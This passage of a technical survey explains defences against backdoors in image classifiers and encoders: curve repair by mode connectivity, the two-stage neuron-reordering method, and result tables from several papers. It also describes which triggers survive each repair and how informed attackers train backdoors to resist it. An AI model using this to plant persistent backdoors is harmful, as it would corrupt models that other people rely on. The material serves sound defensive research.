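The midpoint of the toy example's curve is a perfect network, but in real classifiers Zhao and colleagues found the lowest clean accuracy around t = 0.5. On curves between two untampered VGG networks, accuracy fell by up to 5 percentage points when they trained the curve on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, and by up to 10 points with 1,000. The repair therefore uses a network near one end of the curve.

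The owner cannot measure attack success, so they must choose t using clean accuracy. If the owner has a large test set, Zhao and colleagues suggest moving inward from the end of the curve until clean accuracy has dropped by 6 points. An owner with only the clean data can split it into five parts, train the curve on four, test on the fifth, and repeat with each part held out in turn. Zhao and colleagues suggest allowing a 10-point drop in that case, because accuracy measured on so few images is unstable.

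### Results on a patch trigger

Zhao and colleagues tested the repair on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. They put a white block in the bottom right corner of 10% of the training pictures, gave those pictures one chosen label, and trained two networks on the poisoned set. On CIFAR-10, the two VGG networks classified 85% and 87% of clean pictures correctly, and the trigger failed on only 0.07% and 2% of pictures. For the repair, the researchers used between 50 and 2,500 clean pictures from the test set and measured the results on 5,000 others.

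The table compares the curve with four other methods: fine-tuning, training a new network from scratch on the clean data, pruning followed by fine-tuning, and adding random noise to the weights of each endpoint separately. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (VGG), 2,500 images | CIFAR-10 (VGG), 50 images | SVHN (ResNet), 2,500 images | SVHN (ResNet), 50 images |
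|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve (t = 0.1 for VGG, 0.2 for ResNet) | 88%, 1.1% | 63%, 2.5% | 96%, 2.5% | 82%, 16% |
| Fine-tuning | 84%, 1.5% | 46%, 2.8% | 96%, 14% | 76%, 60% |
| New network from scratch | 50%, 0.4% | 20%, 2.1% | 87%, 3% | 12%, 3.9% |
| Pruning | 88%, 43% | 81%, 82% | 96%, 80% | 89%, 94% |
| Noise, first endpoint | 21%, 97% | 21%, 97% | 13%, 51% | 13%, 51% |
| Noise, second endpoint | 24%, 91% | 24%, 91% | 11%, 42% | 11%, 42% |

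On CIFAR-10, the curve and fine-tuning removed the backdoor about equally well, but the curve gave higher clean accuracy. On SVHN, the curve also removed the backdoor better. With 250 clean images, both methods kept 89% clean accuracy, but attack success was 4.3% for the curve and 63% for fine-tuning.

The amount of clean data affected clean accuracy far more than it affected the backdoor. With the VGG on CIFAR-10, reducing the clean data from 2,500 images to 50 lowered the curve's clean accuracy by 25 points, while attack success rose only from 1.1% to 2.5%. An owner would probably not reach the 50-image result, because clean accuracy there was 22 points below that of the first endpoint. A rule that allows a drop of 6 or 10 points would have stopped closer to the end, where the backdoor is stronger.

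Zhao and colleagues also compared the predictions on triggered pictures with the true labels. Except near the ends of the curve, the error rate on triggered pictures was close to the rate on ordinary ones.

The result was also stable across ten curves that the researchers trained for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different random starts and learning rates. They measured four points on each curve, and average attack success was between 0.8% and 3.2% at every point and for every amount of clean data. Average clean accuracy ranged across the four points from 79% to 87% with 2,500 clean images, and from 37% to 69% with 50. The method also worked on CIFAR-100, and on a pair of networks whose training sets had different poisoning rates, 30% and 10%.

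Fine-tuning was harder to configure. With 1,000 clean images and a learning rate of 0.01, it kept more clean accuracy than the curve but left attack success at about 40%. A rate of 0.05 removed the backdoor faster but reduced clean accuracy more. Zhao and colleagues point out that an owner who cannot measure attack success has no good way to choose between such settings. The same difficulty applies to t, whose best value varied. They report t = 0.1 for the VGG on CIFAR-10 and t = 0.7 for a VGG on SVHN.

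The evidence is weaker for the version meant for owners with a single network. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of a backdoored VGG on 2,000 images and joined it to the original by a curve. Some networks on the curve were free of the backdoor, but so was the fine-tuned copy at its end. When they trained the curve on 250 images, attack success reached zero at t = 0.25, but clean accuracy there was lower than the fine-tuned copy's, so in this test the owner would have done better to use the copy.

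### Two explanations and an informed attacker

Zhao and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of a backdoored network to see whether any large enough change to the weights would remove the backdoor. The copies had low clean accuracy and high attack success, and the researchers concluded that one is unlikely to find a good network by chance. But the noise on each weight had a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two endpoints in that weight, so a typical copy was about as far from its starting point as the other endpoint was. A network at t = 0.1 on a straight line between the endpoints has moved a tenth of that distance, and the bend in the curve adds an unknown amount. The test therefore shows that large random steps don't repair a network, but it does not compare the curve with random steps of the same length.

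The second explanation uses input gradients, which describe how the loss changes with each pixel of a picture. Two networks with similar input gradients for a picture respond similarly to small changes in it. Zhao and colleagues compared networks on the curve with those at its ends by computing m = |s − 1|/2, where s is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients. The value of m is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 0.5 when they are at right angles. Networks on the curve resembled the endpoints more closely on clean pictures than on triggered ones. This fits the fall in attack success, but it mostly redescribes the change in behaviour and doesn't explain why networks on a curve trained on clean data respond differently to the trigger.

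The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker trains two backdoored networks, connects them with a curve trained on the same poisoned data, and adjusts the endpoints along with the curve so that every network on it has the backdoor. The attacker then releases the two endpoints, and the defender trains a new curve between them on clean data.

On the attacker's own curve, the trigger worked on more than 95% of images. The defender's new curve still removed the backdoor over most of its length, such as from t = 0.25 to t = 0.75, but the safe range had been wider without the informed attack, at about 0.1 to 0.9. A defender who always chose t = 0.1 might have kept the backdoor. At t = 0.27, with 2,500 clean images, clean accuracy was 90% and attack success was 3.8%. Plain fine-tuning did nearly as well against the same attack, with 88% clean accuracy and 4.1%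 attack success. The attack was not especially hard to remove, so the test is weak evidence of how the curve would do against one that resists fine-tuning.

The method also corrected tampering that involves no poisoned data, in which an attacker edits the weights of a trained network so that it mislabels four chosen pictures and classifies the rest as before. At t = 0.1, the method removed all four errors for every network type, dataset and amount of clean data tested. Fine-tuning left one of the four in some cases.

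### The 2021 comparison

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, tested the repair against six attacks on WRN-16-1, a small, narrow 16-layer network. The clean data amounted to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, the same number as in Zhao and colleagues' largest set. They used the same backdoored network for both endpoints and took the network at t = 0.3 on the curve. They also tried a fine-tuned copy as the second endpoint. The table gives attack success rates on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, for the reflection attack and on CIFAR-10 for the others.

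| Attack and trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning | Curve, identical endpoints | Curve, fine-tuned copy as one endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: small checkerboard in a corner | 100% | 17.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Trojan: small square computed from the network itself | 100% | 71.8% | 41.3% | 53.3% |
| Blended: random pattern over the whole picture | 99.97% | 36.6% | 64.3% | 70.7% |
| Label-consistent: correct labels, disturbed pictures, small grid | 99.2% | 75.1% | 33.0% | 42.7% |
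| Sinusoidal: faint stripes over the whole picture | 99.9% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 7.3% |
| Reflection: looks like a reflection in glass | 95.2% | 14.4% | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| Average | 99.0% | 37.4% | 25.6% | 31.8% |

The curve beat fine-tuning on every attack except the blended one, but it left three of the six backdoors working on a third or more of triggered pictures. With identical endpoints, average clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 79.8%. Using a fine-tuned copy instead raised attack success for all six attacks. Li and colleagues' own repair fine-tunes a copy of the network, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity on clean pictures. It reduced average attack success to 7.2%. With 20% of the training set as clean data, both their method and the curve removed nearly all the backdoors.

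Li and colleagues suggest that triggers with complicated noise, whether random or computed to mislead the network, make it harder to train a good curve. This explanation fits the blended and label-consistent attacks, but it fits the Trojan attack less well. The Trojan trigger is a small square about the size of the BadNets trigger, yet attack success after the repair was nine times as high as for BadNets.

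### Where the repair failed in 2025

In a broader comparison, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, trained the curve for 200 epochs on a clean dataset 5% the size of the training set. They took the network at t = 0.4, farther from the end of the curve than in the earlier tests, and counted a repair as successful if attack success fell below 15%.

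The CIFAR-10 experiments used an 18-layer ResNet and 12 attacks, each at three poisoning rates. In 35 of these 36 settings, the backdoor worked in more than 15% of cases before the repair. The curve repair succeeded in only five of those 35, four of them at a poisoning rate of 10%. It barely affected the blended attack at 5% poisoning, reducing attack success from 99.6% to 99.0%. Other repairs also failed to remove this attack but weakened it more, lowering its success to 29.6% with sharpness-aware fine-tuning, 34.9% with I-BAU and 49.5% with fine-pruning.

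The result also depended on the type of network. This table shows attack success rates after the repair when 5% of the training pictures were poisoned. Before the repair, the rate was above 85% in every case shown.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (corner patch) | 7.6% | 55.2% | 70.2% |
| Blended | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| Sample-specific (SSBA) | 92.1% | 81.8% | 62.7% |
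| Warping (WaNet) | 20.8% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Input-aware (a second network makes a trigger for each picture) | 95.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Low-frequency (a smooth pattern without fine detail) | 97.3% | 1.0% | 22.2% |
| Label-consistent | 99.9% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Sinusoidal | 95.8% | 99.9% | 92.0% |

The blended, sample-specific, label-consistent and sinusoidal attacks resisted the repair on all three networks. Against the input-aware and low-frequency attacks, the repair failed almost completely on one network type and succeeded on another. Even the patch trigger, the easy case in the original tests, still worked on more than half of triggered pictures for the VGG and Inception networks.

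On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the attackers poisoned only 0.5% or 1% of the pictures. At the 1% rate, attack success for the patch trigger was 99.9% both before and after the repair. Sometimes the repair increased attack success, as with the label-consistent attack at 1%, where it rose from 33% to 77%. On traffic signs, attack success for the patch trigger fell below 5% at every poisoning rate, while for the blended attack it stayed at 96% or more.

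The repair only slightly lowered the accuracy of the network with the 5% blended backdoor on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 93.7% to 93.2%. Repairing networks without a backdoor, which an owner might do as a precaution, lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on traffic signs and 2.9 on ImageNet-100.

Training the curve requires only a training loss and clean data, so it can also be used on networks that are not classifiers. Peng and colleagues tried it on image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers for other networks to use. For encoders trained with SimCLR, a method that needs no labels, the repair removed the backdoor in four of six tests. Both failures involved classifying house numbers, with attack success rates of 66% and 34%. For an encoder trained with CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, the attack success rate stayed above 96% in all ten tests.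 They trained the CLIP curve for only two epochs because of the batch size, so too little training may partly explain that failure.

*Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack on networks that follow a chosen object through a video. The attacker controls the training and alternates between minimizing tracking loss on clean frames and increasing the distance between the network's internal representations of a frame with and without the trigger. The resulting tracker can lose its object even if the trigger appears in only one frame. The paper reports that the attack resists potential defences. The attack has no target label, and the paper measures its effect by the fall in tracking precision and overlap, so the results can't be compared with the attack success rates of classifiers.

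### What explains the gap

Part of the gap comes from the choice of attack. Zhao and colleagues planted backdoors only with a white block in a corner, and they poisoned 10% of the pictures. In the later tests, corner patches were also among the triggers that the curve removed best, both on the narrow network and on ResNet-18. On ResNet-18, attack success after the repair was 2.0% when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the pictures, 7.6% at 5% and 18.1% at 1%. Fine-tuning also removed the white block from the VGG on CIFAR-10, so that result alone does not show that the curve was necessary.

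The endpoints differed as well. Zhao and colleagues mostly joined two networks that they had trained separately, while Li and colleagues used the same network twice. If both endpoints are w, the formula for the Bezier curve simplifies to

φ(t) = w + 2t(1 − t)·(c − w).

The curve then runs straight from w towards the control point c, turns around halfway to c, and returns to w. At t = 0.3 the network is a mixture of 58% w and 42% c. Training c on clean data and mixing it with w is close to ordinary fine-tuning, so it would probably fail in similar cases.

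Peng and colleagues assume that the defender has one backdoored network. In their detailed example, the sample-specific attack on ResNet-18, they used a slightly fine-tuned copy as the second endpoint. Their list of settings does not name the endpoints for the rest of the comparison. In the example, the loss on triggered pictures stayed low along the whole curve, which they attribute to both endpoints lying in the same loss basin. The toy ring with endpoints 10 degrees apart behaves the same way.

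Suppose the trigger signal passes through one hidden neuron, with a weight of 2 going in and a weight of 2 coming out, so its strength at the output is 2 × 2 = 4. In a separately trained network, the signal will usually pass through a different neuron. Halfway along the straight line between the two networks, each of these neurons has weights of 1 and 1, so the total strength is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. If both networks use the same neuron, as a network and its fine-tuned copy normally do, the strength stays at 4. Averaging weakens the parts that do the ordinary task in the same way, which is why clean loss is high along the line. Training the curve on clean pictures restores the ordinary task but does not push the weights toward restoring the backdoor.

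This account would also explain why, in the original tests, the amount of clean data affected clean accuracy so much and attack success so little. Clean accuracy along the curve is another clue. In the ten-run test by Zhao and colleagues, accuracy was 8 percentage points lower at the worst of the four points on the curve than at the best, even with 2,500 images. In the 2025 comparison, the network with the blended backdoor lost half a percentage point at t = 0.4, as one would expect if the repair had hardly changed the network's behavior.

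An attack designed to resist fine-tuning also resists curve repair, another sign that the repair of a single network resembles fine-tuning. After planting a patch backdoor, the attacker keeps training the network so that the backdoor survives later training on clean data. On ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 10%, attack success after curve repair was 71% for this attack and 2% for the ordinary patch.

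However, the basin explanation doesn't account for the input-aware attack surviving on ResNet-18 and disappearing on the other two networks, or for the patch doing the opposite. It also doesn't explain why a fine-tuned copy was a slightly worse endpoint than an identical one in the 2021 comparison. The patch results for the two VGG networks are hard to compare because the original test and the 2025 test differ in poisoning rate, network depth, endpoints and t.

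Repair along the curve worked far better against the label-consistent and sinusoidal attacks at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 5%, probably because the clean data had a larger error to correct. Both attacks alter only pictures from the target class, which makes up 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so at the 10% rate they alter every picture in that class. The backdoored networks had only 84.5% clean accuracy, probably because they had never seen an ordinary picture of the class. The curve raised clean accuracy to about 90% and reduced attack success to 12.8% for the label-consistent attack and 1.3% for the sinusoidal one. At the 5% rate, the networks started with 93% clean accuracy, and both attacks still succeeded over 95% of the time after the repair. A gain in clean accuracy does not guarantee that the backdoor is removed, however. A blended backdoor designed to resist fine-tuning kept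 an attack success rate of 99.9% even though clean accuracy rose from 90.5% to 92.5%.

None of these comparisons joins two separately trained networks that both have a blended backdoor, though that test would best separate the effect of the attack from that of the endpoints. The original success with separate endpoints has so far been shown only for patch triggers. Most owners also have just one suspect network, and a second one trained from scratch on 2,500 pictures would be inaccurate (50% for the VGG on CIFAR-10). Peng and colleagues therefore make a distant endpoint by reordering the suspect network's own neurons.

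## Repairing a model by reordering its neurons first

Curve repair works best when the second endpoint is as accurate as the suspect network and lies far from it in parameter space. Peng and colleagues make such an endpoint by reordering the suspect network's neurons. The reordered copy gives the same output for every input, so it still has the backdoor, but its weights are a different point in parameter space. Their method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity, trains a curve from the network to the copy, trains another curve to recover lost accuracy, and repeats. The method brought attack success below 15% in every test they ran, but clean accuracy fell by several points on the harder datasets.

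### The same network in a different order

Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons that computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x,

where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. One neuron has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, and the other has −1 and −1. Swapping the neurons changes the input weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), and the output weights in the same way. The two terms of the sum trade places, and the result is still x. But the average of the two weight settings is zero in all four weights, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. Elsewhere on the straight line the output is (1 − 2t)²·x, which is only 0.04x at t = 0.4.

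No curve can avoid this barrier, because the network has no spare neurons. It needs one neuron for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and if either switched, one set of inputs would have no neuron. Larger networks can gradually move a function from one neuron to another, as the toy network for |x| could once it had a third neuron.

Let W₁ be the table of weights into a layer, with one row per neuron, and W₂ the table of weights into the next layer. To reorder the neurons, we rearrange the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way. W₁ becomes P·W₁ and W₂ becomes W₂·Pᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix, a table of zeros with a single 1 in each row and column. The two changes cancel, leaving the network's output the same, because the activation function treats each neuron separately. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count the equivalent settings of a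 ResNet-50 classifier and get a number with about 55,000 digits, compared with about 80 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Ordinary training could have produced any of these copies. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) points out that reordering the neurons of an untrained network and then training it in exactly the same way gives the original trained network with its neurons reordered. A reordered copy may also be disconnected from the original. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves this for networks with two layers of invertible weights and no activation function. Their perfect weight settings form two disconnected pieces, and some reorderings move a setting from one piece to the other.

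### Matching neurons and mismatching them

Researchers first used reordering for the opposite purpose, to combine two separately trained networks. They reordered one network's neurons to correspond to the other's, a step they called neuron alignment.

The usual method feeds the same pictures to both networks and records how strongly each neuron responds. It scores every possible pair of neurons in a layer, for example by the squared difference between their responses summed over the pictures, and looks for the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total. This is the assignment problem, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it without trying every pairing, in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of neurons in the layer. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, estimate that aligning a whole network takes about as much computation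 as one forward pass. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, 2,500 pictures gave them the same alignment as 10,000. Pairing neurons by the correlation between their responses worked better than pairing them by squared difference.

Ainsworth and colleagues aligned two ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10 and found no loss barrier on the straight line between them. On ImageNet the barrier shrank but did not disappear. These results support a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most networks found by ordinary training lie in a single basin once their neurons are in the right order. The evidence so far concerns pairs of networks, and Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that it does not show that a single reordering can connect a network with several others at once.

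Peng and colleagues run the search in reverse. They compare the suspect network with itself and choose, for each layer, the reordering P that maximises

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − P·xᵢ‖²,

where xᵢ lists the responses of the layer's neurons to clean picture i. Reordering does not change the length of xᵢ, so the best P gives each neuron's place to one whose responses overlap with it as little as possible.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the defender has two clean pictures. Neuron A responds to them with (2, 1), neuron B with (1, 2), and neuron C, which responds only to the trigger, with (0, 0). If A and B swap places, the squared difference between the old and new responses, summed over the three positions, is 4. Swapping C with either A or B gives 10. Moving all three, so that each takes another's place, gives the largest total, 12. The search therefore moves the trigger neuron even though neither picture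 contains the trigger. In practice Peng and colleagues compare correlations, as Tatro and colleagues do, but the search works the same way.

### The procedure

The defender needs the weights, some clean data and knowledge of the original training method, but not the trigger. The backdoor must be in the weights and not in an extra module that the attacker has added to the network's design. For classifiers, the clean data amounts to 5% of the training set, and the steps are as follows:

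1. Copy the suspect network and reorder the copy's neurons so that their responses to the clean data differ as much as possible from the original's.
2. Train a Bezier curve from the suspect network to the copy on the clean data for 200 epochs. This is the outward curve.
3. Take the network at t = 0.4 on the outward curve.
4. Reorder this network's neurons so that they match those of the suspect network as closely as possible.
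5. Train another curve for 200 epochs, from the suspect network to the realigned one. This is the return curve.
6. Take the network at t = 0.4 on the return curve and fine-tune it for five epochs at a very low learning rate.
7. Treat the result as the new suspect network and start again at step 1. Stop after three rounds.

The outward curve weakens the backdoor. The sample-specific backdoor had survived on a curve to a fine-tuned copy, but on the outward curve the loss on triggered pictures rose steeply towards the middle. The loss on clean pictures also rose, so the network at t = 0.4 is a poor classifier.

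The return curve recovers accuracy. The network from step 3 is a blend of two neuron orders. Realigning it puts as many neurons as possible back in their old places, which lowers the loss barrier along the return curve. The loss on triggered pictures rises gradually along this curve, while the loss on clean pictures stays well below its level in the network from step 3.

The return curve also brings back part of the backdoor, so one round is not enough. In the earlier example, a trigger signal passes through one neuron with weights of 2 and 2, for a strength of 4. If clean training leaves these weights alone, then at t = 0.4 on the outward curve the neuron has weights of 1.2, and the position it moved to in the reordered copy has weights of 0.8, for a total strength of 1.2² + 0.8² = 2.08. If realignment puts the stronger path back in its old place, the weights at t = 0.4 on the return curve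 are 1.68 and 0.32, and the strength is 2.92, or 73% of the original. Every further round multiplies the strength by the same factor, so three rounds leave 39%. That may be enough, because the network gives the attacker's label only if the trigger signal outweighs the evidence for the true label.

Experiments on real networks are consistent with this. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a few rounds removed several backdoors, including those from the corner patch and label-consistent attacks. At 1%, defending against all the attacks took three rounds. Raising t towards 0.5 weakened the backdoor further but also reduced clean accuracy further.

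Peng and colleagues chose t = 0.4 and three rounds by comparing settings against 12 known attacks on CIFAR-10. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot make that comparison, so the CIFAR-10 results benefit somewhat from hindsight. The same settings also worked on other datasets and network types, though. They did not test a random reordering, so their results do not show how much searching for the least similar neurons helps.

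The repair takes a lot of computation. Training two curves in each of three rounds takes 1,200 epochs on 5% of the data, which is as many training steps as 60 epochs on the full training set. Peng and colleagues originally trained the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning ran for 100 epochs on the clean data, the equivalent of five full epochs. Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences almost never report how much computation the defences need.

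### What the theorem proves

Peng and colleagues also offer a theorem about the loss along the curves. Let A be the suspect network and let B and C be two candidates for the other endpoint. The theorem assumes that:

- in every layer, B's responses to a given set of pictures are at least as close to A's as C's are;
- B and C have weights of the same overall size in each layer, measured as the square root of the sum of squares;
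- the bends of the two curves, meaning the distances of their control points from the midpoints between the endpoints, also have the same size in each layer;
- the activation function and the loss are Lipschitz continuous, which means that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple.

Under these assumptions, the upper bound on the average loss along the curve from A to B is no larger than the bound for the curve from A to C. An aligned copy therefore has the lowest bound and a deliberately mismatched copy the highest.

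The proof bounds the change in the network's responses one layer at a time. In the first layer, the responses at point t differ from A's by at most t times the distance between the endpoints' responses, plus a term for the bend. Each later layer multiplies this bound by the size of its weights and the Lipschitz constant, then adds a term for its own difference. Every quantity in the bound except the distance between the endpoints has the same size for B and C, so the endpoint farther from A has the larger bound.

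A larger upper bound does not imply a larger loss. For example, a loss bounded by 5 may be 0.1 while a loss bounded by 1 is 0.9. Tatro and colleagues, who proved an earlier version of the theorem, explain that the activation function makes it hard to compare the losses directly, so they bound each one separately and discuss when the bounds are tight. Their argument bounds the loss on the best curve by the loss on the straight line, which can be much higher, as it was for the classifiers that Garipov and colleagues joined.

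The theorem also raises the bound for clean and triggered pictures alike, so it can't explain why a repair would harm the backdoor more than the ordinary task. It requires the bends of different curves to be the same size, but nothing in the training ensures this. Because the defender chooses the reordering using clean pictures, it may not maximise the differences on triggered ones.

In one of Peng and colleagues' experiments, the bound is a poor guide to the loss. Acting as an attacker, they used both clean and poisoned data to train a curve between a backdoored network and its mismatched copy, adjusting the endpoints as well. The loss on triggered pictures stayed low along that curve. When they trained the defender's curve on clean data alone, it left the attacker's low-loss region and passed through weight settings with a much higher loss on triggered pictures. Clean training restores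 only the ordinary task, as it does with separately trained endpoints.

### Results on image classifiers

The main tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100. Every repair used clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Each setting combined an attack with a poisoning rate. Before repair, the backdoor worked on more than 15% of triggered pictures in 35 settings on CIFAR-10 and 21 on ImageNet-100. The table shows how many of these settings each repair brought below 15% attack success, and the clean accuracy after the same repair of a network without a backdoor. SAU, the only repair new to the comparison, searches for small input changes that mislead the network and trains the network to resist them.

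| Repair | CIFAR-10 successes (of 35) | ImageNet-100 successes (of 21) | Accuracy without a backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without a backdoor, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 93.1% | 84.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 10 | 6 | 92.1% | 82.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 17 | 10 | 93.1% | 84.3% |
| Curve repair | 5 | 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 20 | 3 | 83.1% | 77.8% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 20 | 5 | 91.3% | 82.9% |
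| I-BAU | 19 | 8 | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| SAU | 31 | 19 | 90.0% | 76.9% |
| Two-stage method | 35 | 21 | 91.1% | 81.4% |

Neural Cleanse first checks a network for a backdoor and leaves the network unchanged if it finds none. The two-stage method also succeeded in all 16 tests on VGG-19 and Inception-v3 networks, where the highest attack success rate after repair was 9.1%. Part of its advantage over curve repair is training time, since curve repair trained a single curve for 200 epochs.

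The blended trigger was among the hardest to remove. After the two-stage repair it still worked on 12.5% of pictures on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%, and on 12.6% on ImageNet-100 at 0.5%. The other repairs left it working on at least 25% of pictures in that CIFAR-10 setting. For comparison, *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) found that the blended trigger produced the attacker's label in 2–3% of cases on CIFAR-10 networks never trained on it. The highest rate after the two-stage repair was 14.5%, just under the limit, for Narcissus, an attack that adds an optimised pattern to pictures of the target class and leaves their labels correct.

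The ranking depends on the limit set for attack success. If a repair must bring attack success below 5%, SAU succeeds in 26 of the 35 CIFAR-10 settings and the two-stage method in 19. On ImageNet-100, SAU succeeds in 18 of 21 settings and the two-stage method in 14. Peng and colleagues did not report recovered accuracy, so it is unknown how many triggered pictures the repaired models classify correctly.

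SAU's lower attack success came with lower clean accuracy. Across the 21 ImageNet-100 settings, average clean accuracy after repair was 74.2% for SAU, 78.8% for the two-stage method and 83.6% for sharpness-aware fine-tuning, which removed few of the backdoors. SAU also sometimes ruined a network. In one case, a traffic-sign classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 10%. The two-stage method kept at least 97% accuracy on traffic signs in every setting.

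On CIFAR-10, the two-stage method usually lowered accuracy by two to four points. On ImageNet-100, it usually lowered accuracy by four to seven points for networks that started at about 84%. The largest drop, from 84.9% to 75.9%, came with the blended attack at a 1% poisoning rate.

Part of this loss is unrelated to the backdoor. Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should also run each repair on a matching network trained without poisoned data, to see how much accuracy the repair takes from any network. They name Peng and colleagues as one of two teams that had reported such a figure. The two-stage method lowered the accuracy of networks without a backdoor by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10, 0.9 on traffic signs and 2.9 on ImageNet-100. The ImageNet-100 figure is an unreliable baseline, because curve repair also lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on the network without a backdoor but raised it on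 nearly all the poisoned ones. Peng and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Apparent gains in accuracy need the same caution. The CIFAR-10 accuracy of the network with a warping backdoor at a 10% poisoning rate rose from 90.6% to 92.0% after the two-stage repair. Xu and colleagues found similar gains in BackdoorBench and traced them to a setting that never lowers the learning rate when training networks with this backdoor. This leaves the networks undertrained, so almost any further training improves them. Peng and colleagues built on BackdoorBench's code but report lowering the learning rate in their own attacks, so their gain may have a different cause.

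### Encoders trained without labels

Most of the other repairs need labelled images, but the two-stage method and curve repair do not. Peng and colleagues therefore also tried the two-stage method on image encoders. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* notes that researchers have studied low-loss paths mainly in classifiers, so less is known about them in encoders.

One of the attacks, BadEncoder, trains an encoder to represent triggered pictures like pictures of a class the attacker has chosen. The researchers measured its effect by training a linear classifier on the encoder's output for another dataset. They repaired SimCLR encoders with clean data equal to 5% of the training set, using two rounds and t = 0.25. In six tests, attack success fell from about 99% to between 1.7% and 10.3%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 7.9 points, from 94.9% to 87.0%.

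SSL-Cleanse, a repair method for such encoders that tries to reconstruct the trigger, did about as well, with attack success between 1.2% and 8.0%. Against CTRL, which hides an invisible pattern in unlabelled training pictures, both methods reduced attack success to about 10% or less in all eight tests. The researchers applied I-BAU and SAU to the encoder and its linear classifier together, which weakened the BadEncoder backdoor but made the network much less accurate. In one test, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 30.1% with I-BAU and to 21.5% with SAU.

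CLIP's training set of 400 million images is not public, so Peng and colleagues instead repaired the model with all of MS-COCO, a public collection of about 120,000 photographs with five captions each. In ten tests, the two-stage method reduced attack success from over 97% to between 0.3% and 5.3%, while a single curve left it above 96%. Each curve was trained for two epochs, but the two-stage method used four curves and the single-curve repair only one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reordering from that of extra training.

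CLIP can also classify pictures without further training by comparing them with written class names. In this mode, the repair lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.0% to 41.6% and on traffic signs from 29.9% to 17.2%. On Pascal VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.1%. Peng and colleagues suggest that CLIP partly forgot kinds of pictures that are rare in MS-COCO, which resembles Pascal VOC much more than it resembles CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. Repairing a general-purpose encoder with a narrow set of clean data risks the same loss.

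### Attackers who prepare for the repair

According to Abad and colleagues, few researchers test their defences against attackers who know about those defences. Peng and colleagues tested theirs against such an attacker, who also controls the training. The attacker makes a mismatched copy of a backdoored network, trains the whole curve between the two networks on clean and poisoned data, and then releases one endpoint.

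The two-stage repair still worked, leaving attack success between 1.6% and 7.3% for eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. The range was 0.2% to 9.6% on ImageNet-100 with 1% poisoning and 1.9% to 6.1% for SimCLR encoders. Besides the effect of clean training, Peng and colleagues point out that several reorderings can reach the maximum, so the defender's copy may lie in a different basin from the attacker's.

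The preparation did not always make the backdoor harder to remove. For the blended attack on CIFAR-10, attack success after the repair was 7.3% with preparation and 10.5% without it. The two-stage method also worked against attacks made to resist other repairs. For the patch backdoor hardened to survive fine-tuning, at a 10% poisoning rate, attack success was 0.2% after the two-stage repair and 71% after curve repair. At a 1% poisoning rate, SAPA, an attack that chooses its poisoned pictures so that the backdoor sits in a flat part of the loss landscape, succeeded on every triggered CIFAR-10 picture after curve repair and on 7.4% after the two-stage repair.

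The prepared attacker accounted for only the outward curve of the first round. Peng and colleagues did not test an attacker who simulates the whole repair during training, including the return curve, the later rounds and the defender's use of only clean data.

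## Training a compressed subspace when several contributors poison the data

When a dataset has many contributors, several of them may try to plant backdoors in the same network. *Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022) presents a defence for someone who holds all the data, knows who supplied each part and has not yet trained the network. The defender trains one set of weights per contributor, keeps the sets close together, and classifies with a mixture of them. The defence builds on Datta and Shadbolt's earlier finding that independent attackers make one another's triggers less effective, though later work found that this does not hold in general.

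### How attackers spoil one another's triggers

In the earlier study *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, Datta and Shadbolt (2022) simulated a training set that a defender and N attackers build together. Each attacker poisons a share p of their contribution. If 100 attackers supply 90% of the data in equal parts and each poisons 55% of their part, one attacker's poisoned images make up 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.55, or about 0.5%, of the whole set.

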